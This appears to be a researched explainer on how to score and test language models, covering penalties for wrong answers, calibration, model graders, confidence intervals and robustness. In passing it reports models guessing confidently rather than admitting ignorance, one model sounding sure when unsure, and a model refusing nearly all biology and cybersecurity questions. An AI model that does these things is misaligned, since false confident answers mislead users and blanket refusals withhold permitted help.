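| 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 15 |

Mean accuracy is the share of all attempts that are correct. Here it is 320 out of 500, or 64%, which is the accuracy users can expect if they ask each question once.

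Under a majority vote, the tester scores only the most common answer to each question. The right answer wins on the 60 questions the model got right four or five times. On the 15 questions it got right twice, the result depends on the other three attempts. If those three all give the same wrong answer, they outvote the right one and the score is 60%. If they all differ, the right answer wins and the score is 75% (counting ties as wrong). Voting therefore helps when the model's errors vary, but not when it keeps making the same mistake.

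Under pass@k, where one success in k attempts is enough, the model scores 85% with all five attempts. A tester can estimate pass@2 from the same data. If c of n attempts at a question were right, the chance that k of them picked at random all fail is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C counts the ways of choosing k items. For a question with two right answers out of five, the chance that both picked attempts fail is 3 in 10, so the question scores 0.7. Averaged over all 100 questions, pass@2 is 74.5%. If the tester instead requires all five attempts to succeed, the score is 40%.

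All these figures are correct, so evaluators should choose the one that matches how the product answers. A majority-vote score is fair for an assistant that generates five answers and shows the most common one, which takes five times the compute.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A user asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the computer scientist Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this example of a hallucination, a plausible but false statement, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

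They trace such errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training is supposed to reduce these errors, but the usual scoring rule rewards guessing. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it earns slightly more than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

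*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on plain accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower original score reflected more caution rather than less knowledge.

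### Deriving a penalty for wrong answers

Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. The right deduction depends on how sure a candidate should be before answering.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above 0 only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants the model to answer only above a confidence threshold t therefore sets t = L/(1 + L), which gives

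L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% implies a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second as 2.) Two invented models show what a threshold of 75% does to a ranking:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Plain accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 60 − 120 = −60 |
| Model B | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55 | 55 − 15 = 40 |

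If the two models have the same knowledge, A's 40 extra answers were guesses, of which 5 were right and 35 wrong. Guesses that are right one time in eight raise A's score only if the threshold is below 12.5%, and above that B scores higher.

Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, since a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty that isn't stated. They tested this on four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, using a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On the ordinary SimpleQA questions, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61%. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores, with Gemini 3 Pro rising from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at plain accuracy would have rejected a safeguard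 that cut wrong answers. The experiment can't show how much of the hallucination in released models comes from decisions like that.

Stating the penalty also makes the test less realistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because users rarely mention one. A model could become careful whenever a prompt mentions points but still guess when a user asks about a filing deadline. To find out, testers would need to ask some questions with the penalty stated and some without it.

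Someone also has to choose t. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to real harm on a general benchmark, because the harm depends on the application and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. In a test for a single use, the penalty can be based on real harm. If a tax office judges that one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good, the penalty is 9, and its assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

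### Results from a test that penalises errors

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models without web search on 6,000 factual questions covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer under instructions that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. An answer that is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the key is 24.8, neither gains nor loses points.

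In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, which means it got about 12% of the questions wrong. The October 2026 version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions can't explain the rise.

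The net score of 67 depends on a lenient penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the same answers would earn 79 − 36 = 43 points. With a penalty of 9, they would earn 79 − 108 = −29, less than the 0 points a model would earn by never answering. Fable 5.2 might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated the higher penalty, but nobody can tell from the published score.

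The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so questions it answered correctly don't count. Fable 5.2's rate works out at roughly 57%, while the lowest, Gemini 4 Carbon's, is 4%. Two invented models show why a low rate need not mean trustworthy answers:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
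|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable model | 90 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 5% |
| Ignorant model | 10 | 9 | 81 | 10% | 47% |

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current list. For an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI changed the model's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said its fixes were meant to best estimate the performance users would get. The changes increased the reported improvement between the two models from a factor of about three to nearly five. Counts of right answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions would have let readers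 see what had changed.

The choice between A and B also comes up between versions of one model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without reference material. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, so its plain accuracy is higher but its net score is slightly lower.

### When silence scores too well

Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that never answered would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models of November 2025. Developers might respond to penalties for wrong answers by making their models refuse difficult questions, but a taxpayer who gets no answer can miss a deadline, just as one who gets a wrong answer can.

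Jackson and colleagues reply that real models don't behave this way. Of the models they tested, the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. Answering nothing has also become a poor strategy under a penalty of 1, now that the leading model scores 67. It is still a good strategy under strict penalties. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 unless they used the safeguard, so each would have done better by answering nothing.

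Testers can deal with this by penalizing abstentions too. If a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention loses half a point, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p − 3(1 − p) is greater than −0.5, which means above 62.5% confidence instead of 75%. Model B would then score 20, and a model that abstained on all 100 questions would score −50. A simpler method is to set a separate limit on refusals, like the 5% that China's standard allows on questions a model should answer.

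Some refusals come from safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. Claude Fable 5, for example, blocks certain requests, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how two testing companies scored these substitute answers. Artificial Analysis recorded them on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index and included them in the score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the substitute answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. It also reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

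Vals AI's first score describes the service a customer would buy, and its second describes what Fable 5 does on its own. Both are useful, but neither shows how much Fable 5 knows about biology. If a report counts right answers, wrong answers, admissions of ignorance and policy refusals separately, readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits them. Doing so takes the tester almost no extra work.

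### Scoring a model's confidence

Many answers lie between a flat statement and "I don't know". A model can give an answer with 70% confidence, and the user can decide whether that is enough. This helps only if the model is well calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its Opus 5 model sounded confident about an answer it was unsure of.

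To measure confidence, testers need a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that a rule is proper if a model does best on average by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and result, is proper. The table compares it with a rule that leaves out the squaring, for a model that is right 70% of the time. Neither score is subtracted from 1 here, so lower is better.

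| Confidence the model states | Average squared gap (Brier) | Average gap without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, the model does best by stating 70%, which is the truth. Without squaring, it does best by claiming certainty.

Developers can use the same rule in training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the squared gap. The model states a confidence with each answer, and a program withholds the answer if the confidence is below a threshold t. An accountancy firm could then set t at 50% and a tax office could set it at 90%, using the same model and test results.

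A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right. They prefer to check behaviour by running the test at several stated confidence thresholds and seeing whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 90%, more than 90% of the answers it gives should be right.

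### Rubrics for long answers

A customer who asks whether to set up a company needs a page of reasoning, and no answer key can list every good answer. Testers instead use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, often with points for each. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 conversations about health, with rubrics that physicians wrote.

The first decision is whether to score individual statements or whole answers. Suppose each answer contains 20 factual statements, and each statement independently has a 98% chance of being right. Accuracy per statement is 98%, but only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of answers contain no errors. Both figures are valid, but a seller will prefer to report the first because it is higher.

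Adding up points can also hide a serious mistake. An answer about company tax could earn nine points out of ten for its structure, tone and coverage while inventing an exemption. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion in the rubric. WildBench, which uses real users' requests, is more lenient about errors. Its ten-point scale allows 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a false answer that looks helpful.

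### Checking the grader

Human grading is slow and expensive, so testers usually give the rubric to another language model. Model graders have biases, too. They sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. They may also favour the first of two answers, and writing that resembles their own.

A tester can check for these biases by padding a wrong answer with irrelevant detail or swapping the order of two answers, neither of which should change the marks. To check for favouritism, the tester can have graders from different developers mark the same work. Favouritism matters less when there is a short answer key. Jackson and colleagues used a Google model to grade all 36 models, including Google's, because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. A grader checking answers against a key such as 24.8 has much less room to favour anyone than one judging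 an essay.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to decide deliberately whether to automate scoring, given the limits of what a machine can score. If they do automate it, the Network advises checking the automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

The percentage of decisions on which a grader and humans agree can be misleading. For the tax assistant, two advisers checked 60 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 57, or 95%. Suppose the advisers considered 48 of the 60 answers right and 12 wrong, and all three disagreements were wrong answers that the grader had passed. The grader then missed a quarter of the errors and overstated accuracy in the sample by five percentage points. A grader that passed every answer would still have agreed with the advisers 80% of the time.

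Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond what chance would produce. The advisers passed 80% of the answers and the grader 85%, so they would agree on 71% by chance alone. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

No single agreement threshold would suit every task, because experts also disagree with one another. If two tax advisers reach a kappa of only 0.7 on difficult questions, a requirement of 0.8 for the grader would have no clear meaning. A sensible standard would require the grader to agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other on the same kind of answer. It would also set a minimum share of wrong answers that the grader must catch, such as 90%, because missed errors inflate the score.

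To measure that share, the advisers need to see enough wrong answers. The grader marked 252 of the assistant's 300 answers right and 48 wrong. The advisers could check all 48 and a random 100 of the 252. If they found three good answers among the 48 and six bad ones among the 100, the tester would estimate about 15 bad answers among the 252. The corrected total would be 252 − 15 + 3 = 240, so the report should give an accuracy of 80% rather than 84%. The advisers would have to repeat the check whenever the tester changed the grader or evaluated a new model with a noticeably different writing style, because a grader that judges short answers well may mark too many bad long answers right.

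## How much uncertainty a score carries

Even with perfect grading, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test. A different set of 300 tax questions might have included a few more or a few fewer that the assistant could answer. A standard has to allow for this before it uses scores to rank models or enforce a pass mark.

### The margin around one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a test score and the model's true accuracy. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error is

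√(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If a tester repeated the test many times with new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The tax assistant's score of 92% on 200 routine questions has a standard error of √(0.92 × 0.08/200), or about 1.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 96%, so the result doesn't show that the assistant meets a 90% pass mark.

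Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. For the whole interval to lie above 90%, a test would need about 710 questions if the score is 92% and about 3,150 if it is 91%.

The formula works badly on small tests. For 19 right answers out of 20, it gives an interval from 85% to an impossible 105%, while the Wilson interval, which most statistics software offers, runs from 76% to 99%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions but advise against it for those with fewer than a few hundred. Neither interval accounts for errors in the answer key, contamination or unrepresentative questions.

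### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two meanings of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

Two hypothetical models, each scoring 80% on 100 questions, show why the two need different intervals. The first always gets the same 80 questions right, while the second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every run. The table gives the margin of error in percentage points.

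| | Benchmark accuracy, one run | Benchmark accuracy, ten runs | Generalised accuracy, one run | Generalised accuracy, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on fixed questions | 0 | 0 | ±8 | ±8 |
| Failures at random | ±8 | ±2.5 | ±8 | ±2.5 |

The first model would get the same score on every run, so one run is enough to measure its accuracy on this benchmark. But another 100 questions might include 12 or 28 that it can't answer, and rerunning the original questions won't show how many. The second model's score varies only because of chance in how it answers each question, and averaging over more runs reduces that variation.

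Real models fall between these extremes. According to NIST, the usual standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a particular benchmark even though the evidence doesn't show a difference on similar questions. A pass mark that protects future customers concerns generalised accuracy, so it needs the wider interval.

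Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, which estimates both kinds of variation. In a simple version, each language model has an ability a and each question a difficulty d. The chance p of a right answer follows from

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − d.

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 73% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, whose width measures the variation between questions. The variation within a question is the luck that remains once its difficulty is known, such as whether a model with a 73% chance succeeds on a particular run. Running each question several times helps to separate the two, because a single wrong answer could come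 from a difficult question or from bad luck.

Keller and colleagues tested the GLMM on 22 leading models using GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. In the same analysis, chemistry was the hardest subject in GPQA-Diamond for these models, and the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly predicted how hard the questions were for the models.

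The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions that evaluators can only partly check, such as a bell-curve distribution. A standard could allow a GLMM but require evaluators to report the simple interval as well, so that a pass never depends on an assumption readers can't see.

### Repeated runs and related questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates that, when question difficulty is evenly spread, running every question twice makes the confidence interval for generalised accuracy about 18% narrower than running each once, and no number of runs can make it more than 42% narrower. The tester should average the runs for each question and calculate the standard error from those averages. Treating five runs of 200 questions as 1,000 independent results would make the interval too narrow.

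Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for more runs. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60% chance of answering a true/false question correctly always gets it right, and one that had a 40% chance always gets it wrong. This removes the randomness in the answers to each question but increases the variation between questions, which triples in one of Miller's examples.

Related questions also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose the 300 tax questions were about 60 imaginary customers, five for each. If the assistant makes a mistake about a customer's situation, it may get all five wrong. If results for the same customer have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 questions provide only as much information as 300/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent ones. The margin around a score of 84% then grows from about 4 points to about 7.

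Miller measured this effect with Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for groups of related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths problems in several languages, the standard error almost doubled. A standard should therefore require testers to report the number of independent groups as well as the number of questions.

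Adding more questions does not average out the effect of the choice of grader either. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used model graders to judge pairs of chatbot answers, and his target was the average result across three graders and five wordings of the grading prompt. Intervals based on one grader and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, they narrowed around that one grader's result and contained the target only 78% of the time.

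### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, the tester can compare them question by question. Suppose one model gets 252 of 300 questions right (84%) and the other gets 240 (80%). If the tester treats the scores as if they came from separate tests, the difference is 4 points with a margin of error of about 6, so either model could be better.

The results on individual questions may show which assistant is better. Suppose both assistants were right on 232 questions and both wrong on 40, while the first alone was right on 20 and the second alone on 8. Only those 28 disagreements bear on which is better, and the margin around the difference shrinks to about 3.4 points. The interval then runs from 0.6 to 7.4 points in favour of the first assistant. This paired comparison needs no extra testing, but it requires the results for each question.

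Comparing scores question by question works especially well for two versions of one model, because they tend to fail on the same questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, 2026) reports tests that can attribute a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3% to real damage rather than chance, for example after engineers compress a model to make it cheaper to run.

Many published rankings lack this precision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the score gaps were too small for a benchmark of that size to detect reliably, and the number rose to six after Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject. The criterion is stricter than ordinary statistical significance because it requires a benchmark large enough to detect a gap of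 that size 80% of the time.

Power analysis answers this question before the test. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For a paired comparison, Miller gives the number of questions needed as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the difference between the models' results on a question. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power. With V = 1/9 and δ = 3 points, the test needs about 969 questions. If the number is fixed, extra runs can help. Under somewhat different assumptions, Miller calculates that ten runs instead of one on a 198-question test reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5.

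A standard that requires a power analysis should state the formula, because common tools make mistakes easy. In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. Comparing them needs 1,028 questions, but three widely used methods give 515 if the user applies a familiar shortcut for paired data.

### What developers report

No survey seems to have measured how often current model reports include intervals, but a smaller review suggests practice is uneven. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Google's gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

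An interval can also describe the wrong kind of uncertainty. Messing found that several benchmarks calculate their intervals only from repeated runs of the same tasks, so the intervals don't show how the model would do on other tasks. OpenAI uses this approach, resampling attempts at each problem, and has warned that it "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 computer tasks. Its published uncertainty intervals did not overlap for four of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated the intervals to account for the choice of tasks and of harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), they overlapped for all 16 pairs. The order of the models in each pair could therefore change with other tasks or another harness, though overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good.

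*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a voluntary reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires a measure of uncertainty as a minimum and the number of runs for full credit. A general standard could adopt both rules and also require evaluators to state whether the interval covers new questions or only new runs of the same questions.

### Showing that failures are rare

Verifying a limit on seriously harmful failures takes a far larger test. A system with failure rate f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a failure, and this chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. If no failures occur in n trials, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

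The hypothetical standard for tax assistants allowed at most one answer in 400 to contain an error that leads to a penalty, and one in 100,000 to contain an error that leads to serious loss. Showing that an assistant meets the first limit takes about 1,200 trials without a failure, and the second takes about 300,000. If one of those 300,000 trials failed, the number needed would rise to about 474,000. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 rewordings of each of 100 questions would not count as 300,000 trials.

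Even a product well within the limit will often fail this test. A product with a true rate of one in 200,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of a clean run of 300,000.

Showing that a model rarely fails can be easier than showing that it fails less often than another model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers two models, one that gives harmful answers 1% of the time and one that does so 0.5% of the time. A test would need about 3,679 prompts per model to detect this difference with 80% power. With the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a popular benchmark, the power would be only 22.6%. But if a model gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, that result would support a failure rate below about 0.6% on requests of that kind.

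Targeted testing can reduce the number of runs needed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems by changing names and numbers. Failures clustered on a few inputs. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of a model's failures came from variants with the fraction 2/7. The researchers tested such inputs more often and reduced their weight in the result to match how often they occur. In the best case, this gave the same precision with 156 times fewer runs.

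For the tax assistant, a tester might find that foreign pensions cause most serious errors but make up 1% of customers' questions. The tester could devote half the test to foreign pension questions and give each failure there a weight of 1/50. This requires knowing what customers ask, and a dangerous topic that nobody has noticed may still get too few trials. Kim and colleagues also had answers that a computer could check, whereas tax advice may need an expert to grade it.

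A second safeguard can help more by reducing the number of trials needed. Suppose a reviewer checks every answer before the customer sees it. If the assistant made no serious errors in 3,000 trials, that would support a serious error rate below one in 1,000. If the reviewer caught all of 300 planted errors, that would support a miss rate below one in 100. Together, these results give a rate of roughly one in 100,000 for serious errors reaching the customer, with 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. The calculation fails if the reviewer tends to miss the errors the assistant makes, so the planted errors should be mistakes that such assistants have really made.

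### Who bears the doubt at the pass mark

When an interval includes the pass mark, it is unclear from the test whether the product is good enough. A standard could compare only the score with the mark. A stricter rule would pass a product only if its whole interval lies above the mark, and a more lenient one would fail it only if the whole interval lies below. The table shows the chance of passing a 200-question test with a pass mark of 90%, using the simple formula for the interval.

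| True accuracy | Score alone | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3% | Under 1% | 47% |
| 90% | 56% | 6% | 98% |
| 92% | 88% | 26% | Over 99% |
| 95% | Over 99% | 87% | Over 99% |

Under the lenient rule, users bear the risk that comes from an uncertain score, and almost half the products with 85% accuracy pass. The rule also rewards poor testing, because a smaller test has a wider interval. A developer could pass with 80% on 50 questions but would need 85.5% on 200.

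The strict rule counts uncertainty against developers. A product that is two points better than required passes only about a quarter of the time with 200 questions, and about 80% of the time with 1,500. If each question costs $20 to write and grade, the larger test costs $30,000 instead of $4,000, and the product may still fail. The added cost matters much more to a small company than to a large one.

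For products whose errors can seriously harm people, the case for the strict rule is stronger, because developers, unlike customers, can pay for more questions. A standard can make the rule fairer by using power analysis to choose enough questions that a product a stated distance above the mark will usually pass. It should also specify a sound method for calculating the interval. The strict rule is meant to pass a product exactly at the mark about 2.5% of the time. The table shows 6% because it uses the simple formula on 200 questions, and the Wilson interval would lower this to about 2%.

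The lenient rule makes more sense for withdrawing a product that has already passed. If a regulator retested a product with 92% accuracy every year on 200 new questions and judged it by the score alone, each test would have about a one-in-eight chance of wrongly removing it from the market. Withdrawing the product only if the whole interval fell below the mark would almost eliminate such mistakes, though the regulator would need a large test to detect a real but modest decline.

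Any of these rules becomes weaker if developers can retake the test and report only a passing score. A product with 88% accuracy has about a 23% chance of scoring at least 90% on 200 questions. Over five attempts with new questions each time, its chance of passing at least once is about 72%. A standard therefore needs to require developers to register each attempt before it starts and count all the results.

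## Whether robustness comes with accuracy or must be required separately

Even a precise score describes a model under one set of conditions. In use, customers misspell words, phrase the same question differently and write in their own variety of English, and the tools behind a model sometimes fail. If more accurate models also cope better with this ordinary variation, a standard needs only accuracy tests. If they don't, it needs robustness tests too, and these are expensive. A tester who adds five rewordings of every question has six times as many answers to grade. (Deliberate attacks are a separate problem, because an attacker searches for the one wording that fails.)

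### Planning a robustness test

ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025) sets out a procedure for all kinds of neural networks, including those that recognise images or speech. The organisation first defines the domain and lists the perturbations. It can work downwards from the domain, for example by dividing the tax assistant's customers by device and command of English, or upwards from failures, for example by reading conversations in which customers complained. The draft recommends working downwards at the planning stage.

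It must then justify the threshold for each perturbation from the task, the use and existing knowledge. The draft contains no numbers of its own, so it is a standard for method. A plan for the tax assistant might look like this:

| Change | How the tester makes it | Largest drop allowed | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Swap neighbouring letters in one word in ten | 3 points | Many customers type on phones |
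| Rewording | Two advisers rewrite each question | 5 points | No two customers phrase a question alike |
| Language variety | Speakers of Indian and Nigerian English rewrite each question | 5 points | These customers pay the same price |
| Tool fault | The tax-rate database fails on one call in five | 10 points | Faults are rare, and the assistant can ask the customer to try later |

Shuffling the answer options in multiple-choice questions is a common robustness test, but it does not belong in this plan because the assistant's customers never see answer options.

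The tester measures the effect of each change separately where possible, and then the effects of meaningful combinations, since the separate effects may not add up. For example, a model may work out a misspelt word from the rest of the sentence, but may fail to if the sentence is also in an unfamiliar dialect.

After release, the organisation must regularly collect data that represents actual use and check it against the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. It should also retest after moving the model to hardware or software that does the arithmetic differently. A company that rents its model from a host may not know when this happens, so it would need a contract that requires the host to notify it.

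### A fall from 90% to 84%

Suppose an improved version of the tax assistant answers 900 of 1,000 new questions correctly, and 840 when the same questions are reworded. Rewording lowers its accuracy by 6 percentage points, or 6.7% of the original score, and raises its errors from 100 to 160, an increase of 60%.

The choice of unit can change which assistant appears more robust. If another assistant falls from 60% to 55%, it loses fewer percentage points than the first (5 versus 6) but a larger share of its original accuracy (8.3% versus 6.7%). The ISO/IEC draft refers to the difference between the results without specifying which measure to use, so a standard for language models should choose one.

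A limit on the drop in accuracy doesn't guarantee an accurate assistant. An assistant that falls from 50% to 49% would pass a 5-point limit, while one that falls from 95% to 89% would fail it. A standard therefore also needs a minimum score under the changed conditions.

As in the earlier example of 100 questions, the drop also does not show how many individual answers changed. A net loss of 60 right answers could mean that 60 went from right to wrong and none went the other way, or that 160 right answers became wrong while all 100 wrong ones became right. The same 6-point drop could therefore involve changes to anywhere from 6% to 26% of the answers. Suppose the assistant lost 90 right answers and gained 30, so that 12% of its answers changed.

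*REEL* (2026) reports losses and gains separately. It compared a small open model's answers to questions about videos when the model received either still frames or text. On one benchmark, average accuracy differed by less than two points, but 28.7% of the results changed. With text instead of frames, 13.5% went from correct to incorrect and 15.2% went from incorrect to correct.

The tax assistant's 90 losses and 30 gains also give a margin of error of about 2.1 points, so the true drop could be as small as 3.9 points, within the 5-point limit. The assistant still fails under the draft because the rule compares the measured drop with the limit without allowing for uncertainty.

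### Applying the method to open-ended text

Measuring the drop in performance works with any scoring rule, so it can be used for open-ended text. For language tasks, the draft refers to ISO/IEC 23282 for the choice of metric.

The draft's other main method is to count how often a perturbation changes the output when it shouldn't. In one example, a tester swaps neighbouring letters at random and checks whether the output stays the same. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, which makes the test easier to run. This works well for a program that labels reviews as positive or negative, but a model writing a page of tax advice may word it differently each time, even if the question stays the same. The tester would have to decide whether two pages give the same advice, probably with a model grader, and repeat the original questions to see how often the advice changes without a perturbation.

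Some changes to a question should change the answer. For example, if a customer mentions another £1,000 of income, the tax bill should rise. The draft allows for this by letting the organisation specify how much the output may vary, but it usually has to write a new reference answer for each altered question when the output is free text.

Other methods in the draft fit language models less well. One treats low entropy as a sign of robustness. Entropy is low when the network gives most of the probability to a few outputs, but it can be just as low when a language model's answer is wrong. The draft also counts organisational measures towards robustness, such as handing over to a person when the system detects an unusual input. An assistant that asks a customer to rephrase a garbled question could therefore count as robust, provided the scoring rule doesn't treat the request as a wrong answer.

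### The case that accuracy brings robustness

Older language models could be extremely sensitive to how a question was presented. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which changing a prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. It also cites GSM-Symbolic, which found that accuracy varied widely when researchers made small changes to maths problems or added irrelevant clauses. In February 2026, two papers drew very different conclusions about later models.

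Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness follows once a model has mastered a task. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each model answered every question in 24 settings, combining two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, two temperatures and three levels of noise. In one of the noisy versions, 70 random characters came before and after the prompt. A question counted as robust only if the model gave the same answer in all 24 settings.

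Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where the models were 95–97% accurate, they gave the same answer in all 24 settings for 81–94% of the reviews. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right in each setting would be right in all 24 only about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less emphasis on measuring robustness, and that very high accuracy on a task is a sign that a model is ready to be used for it.

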